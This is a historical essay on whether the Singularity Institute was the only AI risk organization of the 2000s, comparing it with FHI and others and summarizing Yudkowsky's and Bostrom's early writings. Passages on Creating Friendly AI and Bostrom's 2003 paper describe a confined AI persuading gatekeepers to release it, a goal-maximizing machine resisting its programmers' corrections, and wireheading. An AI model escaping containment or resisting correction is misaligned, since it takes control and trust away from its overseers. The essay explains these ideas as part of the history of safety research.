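# Was the Singularity Institute the only AI risk organization of the 2000s?

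## What the claim says and how to test it

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was an American non-profit founded in July 2000 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, and Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and still operates in Berkeley, California. For most of its existence it has worked on the danger from AI systems more capable than humans, which few AI researchers studied in the 2000s. It has since become known as the first organization to work on that danger, and some less careful accounts call it the only one of that decade.

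Other organizations were also interested in the future of AI in the 2000s. In 2005, Oxford University opened the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research unit led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Foresight Institute and the Lifeboat Foundation were concerned with the dangers of new technology, as were associations of transhumanists, people who favour using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan. AI researchers also had their own professional societies. Whether any of these is a counterexample to the claim about the Singularity Institute depends on exactly what the claim is.

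### The wordings of the claim

The most exact version of the claim comes from the institute itself, now called MIRI. In March 2026 its website still described it as the "first organization to advocate for and work on ASI alignment as a technical problem". ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, and alignment means giving such a machine goals that agree with human values. The words "as a technical problem" narrow the claim, so an earlier group that treated superintelligence as a matter of ethics or public policy would not contradict it. MIRI says only that it was "among the first" to see superintelligence as the most important event of the century.

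MIRI's account of its history also makes the starting date uncertain. In 2000 the founders wanted to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. At some point between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to see that there would be an alignment problem, and the institute then moved most of its research to it. The word "alignment" wasn't used in this sense until more than a decade later. MIRI's sentence can legitimately apply it to work of the early 2000s, but this makes a search for rivals harder, since nobody in 2002 would have used the word.

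The institute's staff made other claims before it changed its name. Luke Muehlhauser, answering questions on Reddit as its chief executive, called it the "largest organization dedicated to" making smarter-than-human AI safe and beneficial, which leaves room for smaller organizations with the same purpose. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, stressed the importance of the institute's work in an endorsement it used in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011), but he did not compare that work with anyone else's. Earlier, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, which the Foresight Institute carried, Yudkowsky listed the subjects the young institute was analysing and added that it had begun to promote its ideas to other AI projects. He did not describe its work as the first of its kind.

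Publishers and journalists tend to credit Yudkowsky personally. Penguin calls him "the founder of the field of AI alignment research" on its page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. *DoomsdAI*, a profile in the newspaper DT Next, dates his warnings to the last twenty years, which means from about 2005, five years after he founded the institute. By contrast, *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2000 to 2012 as the "birth of AI safety organizations" and lists the Singularity Institute, FHI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which was founded after 2009.

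FHI has received much the same praise. When Oxford closed it in April 2024, 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* described it as an almost two-decade-old organization focused on the existential risks from AI. FHI's own closing statement, which 404 Media quoted, was more modest, listing AI alignment as one of ten ideas in whose "germination" the institute had been involved. Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, credits FHI with giving the world the concept of existential risk, but reports that its early research was mainly about the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory or attention. His account makes 404 Media's description doubtful for FHI's first years, though FHI could still have pioneered research on AI risk without focusing on it from the start.

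None of these statements contains the word "only". Muehlhauser's "largest organization dedicated to" comes closest to claiming that the Singularity Institute was the only *dedicated* organization, but it is still weaker. Showing that the institute was the only such organization of the 2000s takes more evidence than showing it was the first, because it also requires checking every plausible candidate in every year through the end of 2009 to confirm that none joined it.

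### The ideas that the claim takes for granted

The institute's work is based on an argument from "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed humans at all intellectual work would also design machines better than humans do. Its successor would be better again, and intelligence would soon far exceed the human level. Good called this the intelligence explosion. *Timeline of AI safety* quotes him as saying that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who worry about advanced AI think this condition may not be met. The institute's early term "seed AI" means an AI built to understand and rewrite itself, and so to set off the process Good described.

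Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an answer to the problem. The abstract of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treats whether a human-equivalent mind will benefit the world as a separate question from building one, and sets out to describe the design that would make it benevolent. Yudkowsky wanted to make the machine safe through its goals, and he thought designers would need to study how an AI's psychology might differ from a human's. A Friendly AI would have to stay friendly while it improved itself, which is much harder than making a machine that never changes behave well.

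In a 2002 paper, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either destroy the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Under the second part of this definition, a future in which humans survive under the permanent control of a machine with poor goals would count as an existential catastrophe. Global catastrophic risks are a wider class that includes any event that could do serious damage worldwide, even if humanity would recover. Ough credits FHI, but Bostrom, its founder, published his definition three years before the institute existed, so credit for the concept itself belongs to him. Ough also notes that Bostrom was already writing in 2001 about machine intelligence and nanotechnology as possible obstacles to humanity's future.

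"AI risk" can mean two things. In the narrow sense, it is the danger that AI systems more capable than humans will escape human control and cause a global catastrophe or human extinction. In the broad sense, it is any serious harm from AI, including harm from autonomous weapons, criminal misuse, unsafe robots, and loss of privacy. An engineer who worked in 2005 on keeping a hospital robot from hurting patients was working on AI risk in the broad sense, whether or not they had an opinion about the intelligence explosion.

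### Four words on which the answer depends

An argument in September 2011 shows how much the answer can depend on wording. In *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, posted on LessWrong, a community website that had grown out of Yudkowsky's writings, Kaj Sotala (2011) compared the output of the Singularity Institute (SIAI) and FHI to decide which to donate to. His figures favoured FHI on most counts. In light of them, a commenter objected to an earlier post by Muehlhauser, which had called the Singularity Institute "what currently appears to be the world's leading transhumanist organization", and asked people close to the institute to think before making such claims.

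Muehlhauser was an interested party, since he worked for the institute and had just helped to write the *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011). He replied that he knew FHI well, but had been thinking of independent organizations when he wrote the phrase and had left out "university branches". He offered to clarify the wording. His defence depended on excluding FHI from the comparison, not on any difference between the two institutes' work.

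The discussion then went the other way and added competitors. One commenter held that there were two major transhumanist organizations, so the institute was at least tied. Sotala answered that there were two major ones concerned with existential risk, and that anyone counting all transhumanist organizations would have to add the SENS Foundation and the Methuselah Foundation, which support research against ageing. Another participant in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* searched online for five minutes and found the transhumanist association Humanity+ and the Lifeboat Foundation. Within one thread, the number of candidates had grown from one to six. Four terms in the claim about AI risk allow the same kind of shift.

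"AI risk" is the term in the claim that matters most. In the narrow sense, the institute's rivals are the few groups that took superhuman machines seriously. The broad sense also includes all of machine ethics, the study of how to build moral values into machines. *Timeline of AI safety* traces the term "machine ethics" to a 1987 article by Mitchell Waldrop, and lists a symposium on the subject held in autumn 2005 under the main American society for AI research. The line between the two senses is not always clear. In the 2011 thread, Muehlhauser called *Creating Friendly AI*, the institute's founding text, far more advanced than anything else in machine ethics at the time, which placed it in the same field as work by people who were mostly concerned with nearer dangers.

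The word "organization" is hard to apply to FHI. It had its own name, director and research staff, and private donors provided about half of its 2008–09 budget, according to figures that a commenter under Sotala's post took from its annual report. But it was also part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, which eventually let its staff contracts run out. Muehlhauser's exclusion of university units made some sense for a donor in 2011 who wanted to support an independent charity. It makes less sense in a history of who worked on a problem, because university salaries pay for research just as charity salaries do.

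The word "organization" also excludes individuals, who did much of the early writing. *Timeline of AI safety* includes an April 2000 *Wired* article by the computer scientist Bill Joy, published three months before the institute's founding, a 2002 book on super-intelligent machines by Bill Hibbard, and a 2004 book on catastrophes by the legal scholar Richard Posner. Posner discussed the risk from general AI at some length, apparently without having learned of it from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Bostrom's 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI included the thought experiment of a machine that does nothing but make paperclips. These works show that people outside the Singularity Institute were also thinking about the problem, but they don't bear on whether it was the only *organization* doing so unless some institution was paying the writers for this work.

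The answer for 2001 may differ from the answer for 2004 or 2008, because the Singularity Institute began with the aim of speeding AI up and FHI did not exist for the first half of the decade. A single yes or no for the whole decade would hide these differences.

The remaining phrase, "working on", can describe both a full-time research staff and an association that once invited a speaker. Most of the disagreement about candidates such as the Lifeboat Foundation is over what it means, and a graded scale is most useful for this phrase.

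### Three grades of work

Organizations can be sorted into three grades using evidence that can be checked: the purpose each one stated at the time, the working hours it paid for, and what it continued to produce.

- Dedicated work: the charter, tax filing or mission statement of the period gives AI risk as the main purpose, most paid staff time goes to it, and results appear year after year.
- Programme work: the organization has a wider purpose, but at least one paid person has AI risk as a regular part of the job, and a recognizable line of output continues over several years.
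- Occasional work: there are single papers, talks, conference sessions or endorsements, and nobody has the paid task of following them up.

If an organization does well on one kind of evidence and badly on another, hours and output should count for more than purpose, since a mission statement takes almost no effort to write. Purposes can also be hard to classify. On its American tax returns, the Singularity Institute said its purpose from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of AI safety*. This could describe a safety project or a plan to build what others feared, and the staff's actual work is the evidence for deciding which reading is better.

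Paid time is the strictest of the criteria, and the records for it are uneven. American charities must file an annual return, Form 990, which reports income and spending. *SIAI—An Examination*, a donor's study of the institute's finances, links to the institute's returns for each year from 2002 to 2009. Sotala drew on that study to report that the institute paid salaries to three people in both 2008 and 2009. No comparable public filing seems to exist for a unit inside a British university; a commenter who looked for one found nothing. FHI's annual reports help, but a long staff list can represent few paid hours because FHI's research associates were unsalaried. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, was an associate of FHI while George Mason University paid his salary.

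Even a full salary does not show what a researcher worked on. One commenter in the 2011 thread objected that several people at FHI worked on the philosophy of mind or theoretical physics, with no visible link to existential risk. Bostrom had already given a reason in an earlier discussion, which Sotala copied into the thread. He said FHI lacked enough unrestricted money and had to seek academic grants, which required some work it considered less relevant. So what FHI's researchers were paid to write about counts for more in the grading than what its director would have preferred.

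Inputs can be mistaken for output. Sotala had listed the Singularity Institute's 27 visiting fellows among its achievements, and another commenter replied that visitors are an input and would look just as good on the list if they had "twiddled their thumbs all day". The same caution applies to members, advisers and signatures. They show that people sympathized with a cause, but an organization can collect many of them without doing any research on AI.

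### The candidates

The table lists the organizations that can plausibly claim to have worked on AI risk, in either sense, between 2000 and 2009. It leaves out the two foundations for ageing research because their work has no connection with AI.

| Organization | Founded | Place | Declared subject in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | 1979 | California | The science of artificial intelligence |
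| Foresight Institute | 1986 | California | Nanotechnology and its consequences |
| World Transhumanist Association (later Humanity+) | 1998 | International | The ethical use of technology to extend human abilities |
| Singularity Institute | 2000 | United States; Silicon Valley from 2005 | Friendly, self-improving AI |
| Lifeboat Foundation | 2002 | Nevada | Protecting humanity from existential risks |
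| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2002 | United States | The effects of advanced nanotechnology |
| Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies | 2004 | Connecticut | The ethics of new technologies |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Oxford | Large questions about humanity's future |
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control | 2009 | International | Limits on military robots |

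## What the Singularity Institute did from 2000 to 2009

The Singularity Institute has to meet the same standard as the organizations it is compared with. Besides safety, its staff worked on a programming language, an AI engineering project, an annual conference and the teaching of clear thinking. Whether it was an AI risk organization for the whole decade depends on when its purpose changed from hastening AI to making it safe, and on how much of its later work served the new purpose.

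### When the purpose changed

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted "The Plan to Singularity" to several transhumanist mailing lists, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. He used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, and he and the Atkinses set up the institute that July to bring it about. MIRI (2024), in an account of its own history, explains that they were in a hurry because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. If that were true, a superintelligence would work out what was right and do it, and nobody would need to make it safe.

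Yudkowsky (2004) wrote in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that he made a "huge philosophical blunder" about morality at sixteen and did not acknowledge the problem until he was twenty. He was born on 11 September 1979, so he must have acknowledged it between September 1999 and September 2000, either shortly before the Institute's founding or within weeks of it. He was recalling this several years later, but documents from the time fit his account. In September 2000 he put aside "Coding a Transhuman AI", his design for a superhuman machine, to write what he expected to be a short companion paper on Friendly AI. When Yudkowsky (2001) announced the first version the following April in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, the companion was more than twice as long as the design.

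Other accounts put the turn to risk later. MIRI says that the institute shifted its focus to alignment around 2003, and some reference works give 2005. But safety research began before 2005. In *Creating Friendly AI*, dated June 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that failure could have arbitrarily large negative consequences and that the future of humanity was at stake. He spent more than 200 pages on how to make a machine benevolent, so he very likely no longer thought that intelligence alone would make it so.

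But the institute stayed in a hurry after it dropped the belief that had justified hurrying. When it gained tax-exempt status in 2001, Yudkowsky said its long-term purpose was to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first superhuman intelligence. The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up a dangerous technology voluntarily) with minus signs, and selective support for projects with a plus sign. MIRI's date of 2003 for the end of this phase is believable, because the institute cancelled its main programming project that year. The date of 2005 probably reflects how the institute presented itself. That year it moved from Georgia to California, its staff gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere, and Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for a scholarly book on catastrophes.

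The documents therefore indicate that the institute turned to safety gradually. It began safety research in the autumn of 2000, and by about 2003 safety had become its main purpose.

The institute's tax returns changed more slowly. The return for 2000 used the words "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", but American charities file their returns after the year ends, so this doesn't prove that the founders described their aim this way in July 2000. From 2007 to 2009 the stated mission was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and to foster a research community for both general AI and Friendly AI. The institute kept the aim of developing such a machine until 2010, when it replaced it with developing "the theory and particulars" of a safe one and added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology.

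People who knew the institute still disagree about whether it meant to build a superintelligence itself. Wei Dai, an early critic, argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that it did, and quotes his own suggestion from 2004 that it might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI". In the same discussion, a commenter who had spent about a decade around MIRI's researchers remembered the strategy as making technical progress on alignment, creating a field of researchers, and improving the judgement of decision-makers. But his memories start after the 2000s, and the documents of that decade support Dai's account. The institute wanted to prevent a catastrophe by building a safe superintelligence before anyone else built an unsafe one. Research on such a machine counts as work on AI risk only when it is about making the machine safe, even if the same people also work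 on making it intelligent.

### The goal design in *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky meant his design to work for any AI able to make plans in the real world, including one far beyond human intelligence, so safety had to come from the machine's goals. Designers could not rely on the machine staying stupid or believing something false, because a self-improving machine would become smarter and correct its false beliefs. They also could not assume they could restrain it by force. In three role-playing experiments between 2002 and 2005, Yudkowsky played a confined AI and each time persuaded a human gatekeeper to release him.

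No programmer can list the right action for every situation, so the machine has to derive its actions from more basic aims. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an imaginary planet where two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would adopt their shared goal, find out which side is safer, and send cars there.

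It's harder to protect against a mistake in the machine's basic goals. Suppose a machine tries to maximize a fixed utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every outcome. If its programmers notice an error and try to change the function, the machine has a reason to stop them, because a version of itself with different goals would be worse at achieving its current ones. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky recalled that he had set out to design a utility function that people could correct, and that would stay correctable when the machine rewrote itself.

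Yudkowsky proposed making the machine uncertain about its own highest goals. It would treat what the programmers told it about those goals as evidence, and revise its estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. The machine would then have no reason to resist a correction, because the correction would be useful information about what it was trying to achieve. Yudkowsky added "ethical injunctions" as a further protection, and described ways a goal system could fail. In one, a lesser goal overrides the purpose it was supposed to serve. In another, called wireheading, the machine tampers with its own measure of success.

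*Creating Friendly AI* deals with the architecture of the goal system and leaves aside the content of the goals, according to the Alignment Forum. Nobody had built or tested the design. Foresight Institute chairman K. Eric Drexler and AI researcher Ben Goertzel praised the book, so people outside the institute had read it, but their praise does not show that the design would have worked. Yudkowsky wrote three years later that he had not got the theory right on his first try, "not even close", though he could see in it the foundations of his next proposal.

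### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

By 2004 Yudkowsky had divided Friendly AI into three tasks. Designers had to keep a goal stable while the machine modified itself, choose something good for the machine to do, and find a way to specify a goal without killing everyone by accident. He thought specifying a goal safely was the hardest. For example, an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is about choosing something good to do, which he warned readers was the most fun part to argue about but not the most urgent.

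Yudkowsky complained that most people who considered what values to give a machine proposed a short list of moral principles. He answered with a simplified model in which human values are a sum of many parts, U1(x) + U2(x) + U3(x) and so on, with one part for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. If a programmer copies only ten of them into a machine, it will disregard all the rest. It might, for example, protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. Yudkowsky also denied that the programmers had any more right than other people to choose for the whole species.

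He wanted the machine to work out what people want, in a special sense that he called volition. His example is a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. His decision is box A, while his volition is box B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity and to far harder questions. In outline, the procedure is this:

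1. The machine forms a model of each person's mind, perhaps from a complete reading of the brain.
2. It predicts what each person would want if they knew more and thought faster.
3. It allows for the kind of person each would like to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the machine leaves the wish to kill out of Fred's volition.
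4. It predicts how people would influence one another as they matured together, since nobody's values develop in isolation.
5. It measures how far to trust each result. Yudkowsky named three sources of doubt: "spread" when the prediction is uncertain, "muddle" when the person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" when the present person would find the result hard to understand.
6. It looks for agreement between people, taking account of strength as well as numbers. A strong and clear preference of 10 percent of humanity can outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60 percent.
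7. It acts where there is enough agreement, and needs much more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one.
8. It asks what humanity would want in its place, and can rewrite or replace itself accordingly.

The last step was the main purpose. Yudkowsky called the procedure an "initial dynamic", a starting process good enough to determine what people's extrapolated selves would choose as the real solution. They might prefer a different kind of AI, or none. He also wanted the process to fail safely. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the young AI would wait and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down rather than guess.

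Within two days of writing the essay, he changed his mind about the rules on agreement in steps 6 and 7. He decided they were better suited to a pleasant world than to a starting process, because they could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He left them in to show that he was still working on the problem, and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

The essay describes what a good outcome would be but barely explains how to compute it. Yudkowsky wrote that the machine takes its knowledge of Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces Fred's volition. The essay doesn't show that the extrapolated wishes of billions of people would agree on much, and Yudkowsky conceded that some of the remaining problems might be impossible or ill-defined. But the whole essay is about AI risk in the narrow sense, so it is clear evidence of what the institute worked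 on.

It also contains Yudkowsky's early claim that "only the Singularity Institute has even tried" to address the risk that programmers might choose the wrong morality for a superintelligence and leave humanity to regret it forever. His evidence was that he had not seen any other proposal that took this possibility into account. The claim covers one problem in the design of moral machines, and he was judging his own employer's work.

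### The case for taking the risk seriously

Yudkowsky wrote his earlier texts for people who already expected superhuman machines. Yudkowsky (2008) presented his case about AI risk to a wider academic audience in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky (2006) opened a draft by writing that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it.

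Yudkowsky then compared AI with the other dangers in the book. Analysts can use records of past asteroid strikes to estimate the chance of another in a given year. A well-tested theory can rule out a disaster caused by a physics experiment, or show that its probability is tiny. Nobody has such records or such a theory for AI. Yudkowsky thought this made an AI catastrophe "more worrisome, not less", because nothing sets an upper limit on its probability. He also thought that an AI's intelligence might rise very quickly, in which case people who wait for clear evidence of danger may get it too late to act.

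The "positive factor" in the title is the benefit a well-designed AI could bring, including help against disease and nuclear war. The institute therefore promoted Friendly AI instead of a ban.

The comparison with asteroids shows that ignorance is not a reason to dismiss the risk. But the probability could still be very low, even if no one can set an upper limit on it. To argue that the risk is large, Yudkowsky needed the separate claims that intelligence can grow quickly and that most goals a programmer might specify would turn out badly.

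### Programming, conferences and rationality

In July 2001, five weeks after the release of *Creating Friendly AI*, the institute formally began work on Flare, a new programming language intended to help create a superhuman AI. Dmitriy Myshkin led its development. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, and its staff later told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem to solve. Flare was part of the plan for building AI, as was "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a theory of how minds work that Yudkowsky circulated in draft in 2002.

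In 2008 the institute returned to AI engineering with OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. The project began with a grant from the institute and a large body of software from Goertzel's company, Novamente. A Google programme for student programmers paid eleven interns to work on OpenCog that summer. Goertzel had become the institute's director of research in 2007, but according to Timelines he worked there only on OpenCog and related projects. He was therefore trying to build AGI while Yudkowsky was warning about what it might do. The institute later gave OpenCog less emphasis, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. By February 2011 the institute's staff were telling Karnofsky that publishing generally useful knowledge about how to build AGI could be dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's funding of OpenCog three years earlier.

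The Singularity Summit was the institute's most visible activity. The institute held the first Summit with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel at Stanford University in May 2006, and later ones in San Francisco (2007), San Jose (2008) and New York (2009). The programme covered emerging technologies in general. At the 2009 Summit, Anna Salamon of the institute gave one talk on shaping the intelligence explosion and another on the value of better information, and Yudkowsky spoke about cognitive biases and giant risks. Goertzel spoke about paths to beneficial AGI through virtual pets, robot children and artificial bioscientists.

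The Summits' contribution to work on AI risk is debatable. *SIAI—An Examination*, written by a donor, valued them for making unfamiliar ideas respectable and bringing together people who might solve the problem, but accepted that a conference would not do the research. When the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate organization, in 2012, the observer Joshua Fox called it "always off-topic". The talks by Yudkowsky and Salamon make "always" too strong, but a conference with such a wide programme is weak evidence of work on AI risk.

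The institute also taught rationality, meaning methods for reasoning well and avoiding common errors of judgement. Yudkowsky explained the connection with AI in April 2003, when he told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. He published an introduction to Bayesian reasoning that year and several more essays by 2006. He then wrote the Sequences, the long series of blog posts that led to LessWrong, and finished them in April 2009. The plan did bring in recruits. Many participants in the Visiting Fellows Program, which the institute started in 2009 for students in AI-related fields, had discovered it through LessWrong. But most of what they had read there would have been just as useful to someone with no interest in AI.

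### How much of the work was risk research

There is no record of how much time the staff spent on each subject, so any estimate has to be based on what they produced. For most of the decade, Yudkowsky did the bulk of the research. Safety was clearly his main subject from September 2000 to June 2001, in the spring of 2004, and while he was writing the chapter on AI in 2005 and 2006. He returned to it in late 2008 for a long public debate with Robin Hanson about how fast an intelligence explosion would be. These periods add up to perhaps two and a half of the institute's first nine and a half years.

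Other people contributed more at the end of the decade. The donor's study lists ten papers and talks for 2009. Judging by their titles, four are directly about the dangers or ethics of superhuman AI, including Carl Shulman's "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", and two are about forecasting AI. But the Summit was expensive for such a small organization. In 2007 it cost about $100,000, nearly a third of what the three largest donors gave that year.

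At a guess, between a quarter and a third of the institute's work in the decade was research on AI risk. The share would be well over half if it included all efforts to publicize the danger or recruit people to work on it. Later descriptions agree that outreach was the larger part. MIRI says that from about 2006 to 2012 it mainly tried to build communities focused on existential risk and on general problem-solving. Open Philanthropy, which studied MIRI closely before giving it $500,000, concluded that for several years the institute had mostly explained and publicized the problems of AI safety, and moved to full-time technical research only in 2013. It also credited the institute with writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention.

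The institute's first two or three years count as programme work, rather than dedicated or occasional work, because safety was one part of a project to build AI quickly. From about 2003 the institute was dedicated to safety in its purpose and, if outreach counts, in most of its activity. Its research alone would still count as programme work for most of those years, because it had one main researcher and long gaps between results.

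### GiveWell's assessments

GiveWell was one of the first outside organizations to assess the institute as a charity. In *Singularity Summit*, a June 2010 GiveWell blog post, Karnofsky wrote that advanced AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off discussion of them. He still did not think donating to the institute was a strong opportunity to do good.

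In the comments he explained that supporters moved too quickly from the importance of existential risk to the value of a particular charity. He compared their reasoning to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which someone demands money and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Nick Beckstead, another commenter, replied that small probabilities can be good reasons to act. A voter in an American swing state has roughly a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and voting can still be sensible. A donation with the same chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about seven lives on average, counting only people already alive.

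Karnofsky accepted that small probabilities can matter. He said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures, but he objected that he had no basis for any figure in the institute's case. Beckstead answered that a person can be unsure of the exact probability and still be confident that it is above some low threshold. This is a reasonable point about the danger, but it gives little help in deciding whether a particular group can reduce it.

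In February 2011, Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute. He agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but he doubted that their work would help prevent it, and he saw few achievements to suggest that they had the right team. They had no patents or commercial products, and he doubted the relevance of their publications, which were in philosophy. The staff answered that they had often changed direction, giving Flare as an example, and that they were now trying to publish in academic journals. Karnofsky suggested that people with special insight into AI could prove it in some harmless area, such as speech recognition or translation. The staff disagreed but said they were still discussing it among themselves.

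He criticized the institute's competence and results. He took for granted that its subject was AI risk, which supports grading its purpose as dedicated, and his difficulty in finding achievements fits the low estimate of its research. But part of what he asked for would have been poor evidence of work on safety, since a commercial translation program would have demonstrated its makers' skill in AI but not whether they could control a superintelligence. GiveWell kept its position, and in May 2012 Karnofsky published a long explanation on LessWrong of why it did not plan to recommend the institute to donors.

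## The Future of Humanity Institute before AI became its main subject

FHI is the best candidate for a second AI risk organization in the 2000s. It was part of Oxford, published academic papers steadily, and had a director who had written about superintelligent machines before it opened. But FHI became famous for its AI research only in the 2010s, and that reputation can make its early years look more concerned with AI than they were.

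### Bostrom's paper of 2003

In 2003 Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty, published "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The short paper is about superintelligence, by which he meant an intellect that surpasses humans in social skills as well as in science.

Bostrom began with how a superintelligence would differ from earlier inventions. It could do research itself, so other technologies would arrive much faster. Its owners could copy it as easily as any other software. It could also act on its own plans, and its motives might be nothing like a human's. Bostrom thought it could have almost any goal, even making paperclips, and would resist attempts to change that goal. If he was right, the founders of the Singularity Institute had been wrong to assume, when they were in a hurry to build such a machine, that intelligence alone would make it kind.

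Much would then depend on the first goals that designers gave the machine. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence whose highest goal was friendliness to humans would keep that goal, because a machine that wants to help people has no reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. He wrote that designers might fail by building the machine to serve only themselves or, despite good intentions, by making a mistake in its goal system. His example of such a mistake is the paperclip machine, which converts "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories (quoted in Ough 2025, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*).

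Bostrom thought the total risk would be lowest if someone built a superintelligence as soon as possible, but with great care. A superintelligence could help people survive other dangers, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology, which would build things from individual molecules. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive it without that help and then face superintelligence as well. Yudkowsky held much the same view at the time, and Bostrom cited his *Creating Friendly AI*. But Bostrom offered no design and said little about how to define friendliness precisely or build it into a machine, while Yudkowsky had written a book about how to build it in.

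The paper is about AI risk in the narrow sense. It is evidence of what Bostrom believed when he founded FHI, but it isn't FHI's work because FHI opened two years later.

### Money, staff and goals

FHI's first funding came from James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology and written more than 100 books, many of them about the future. In 2005 he gave Oxford over £70 million, which Ough describes as the largest gift the university had ever received. Most of it went to other research, and FHI received £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, according to its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, the Swedish neuroscientist who wrote the report, worked at FHI from January 2006 until it closed.

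According to a story told at FHI, Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. Ough could not confirm the story, because Martin had died and Bostrom could no longer tell the dinners apart. If the story is accurate, Martin was funding research on humanity's future in general, of which AI was only one part.

FHI's budget was £203,665 in its first year and £263,113 in its second, when it spent £135,815. These figures come from FHI's own reports, which readers quoted in the comments on Sotala's post. By 2008–09 the budget had reached roughly £460,000, of which one anonymous donor provided £161,308.

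Sandberg recalls only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early years, but Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a wiki chronology, names four who joined during 2006, so they may not all have been on the payroll at once. The four were Sandberg; Rebecca Roache, who studied the ethics of human enhancement and new technology; Rafaela Hillerbrand, who studied decisions under risk and uncertainty; and Nicholas Shackel, who worked on theoretical ethics. None of them came to study AI. The staff later shrank, and for about a year between 2008 and 2010 Bostrom and Sandberg were the only active researchers, according to the FHI report that Sotala quoted.

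FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. For this project, FHI and its neighbour, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, studied drugs and other methods of cognitive enhancement. Sandberg writes that the staff tried to produce the papers the funder expected while protecting some time for the questions they really cared about.

Hiring was similarly limited, because philosophers from outside FHI sat on the panels that chose its researchers, and candidates had to produce work that those philosophers would recognize as academic. In September 2009 FHI advertised a two-year fellowship in "interdisciplinary science or philosophy", paying between £28,839 and £38,757. The advertisement, which appeared in Moral Machines' *PostDoc with Nick Bostrom at Oxford* (2009), gave FHI's mission as applying excellent scholarship to "big-picture questions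 for humanity". The next fellow in Rice's chronology, Eric Mandelbaum, was chosen from more than 170 applicants and arrived in June 2010. He worked mainly on the philosophy of mind, and one of his papers was about John Locke's answer to a thought experiment on perception.

FHI's stated goals were also broad. At an event celebrating its founding, Bostrom named three streams of work: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for studying large questions. By 2008, FHI's web pages described catastrophic risk as one of four linked research programmes. AI risk belonged under that heading, along with asteroids, nuclear war and pandemics.

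### A count of the output

FHI's first achievement report covered November 2005 to July 2007. According to Sandberg, it listed 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, 5 books, and 20 reprints and translations, with another 32 papers in preparation. Four or five people could hardly have started and finished all this in under two years, so the totals probably include older work and papers by unpaid associates. Sandberg thinks FHI may have done a fair amount of the research to satisfy grants.

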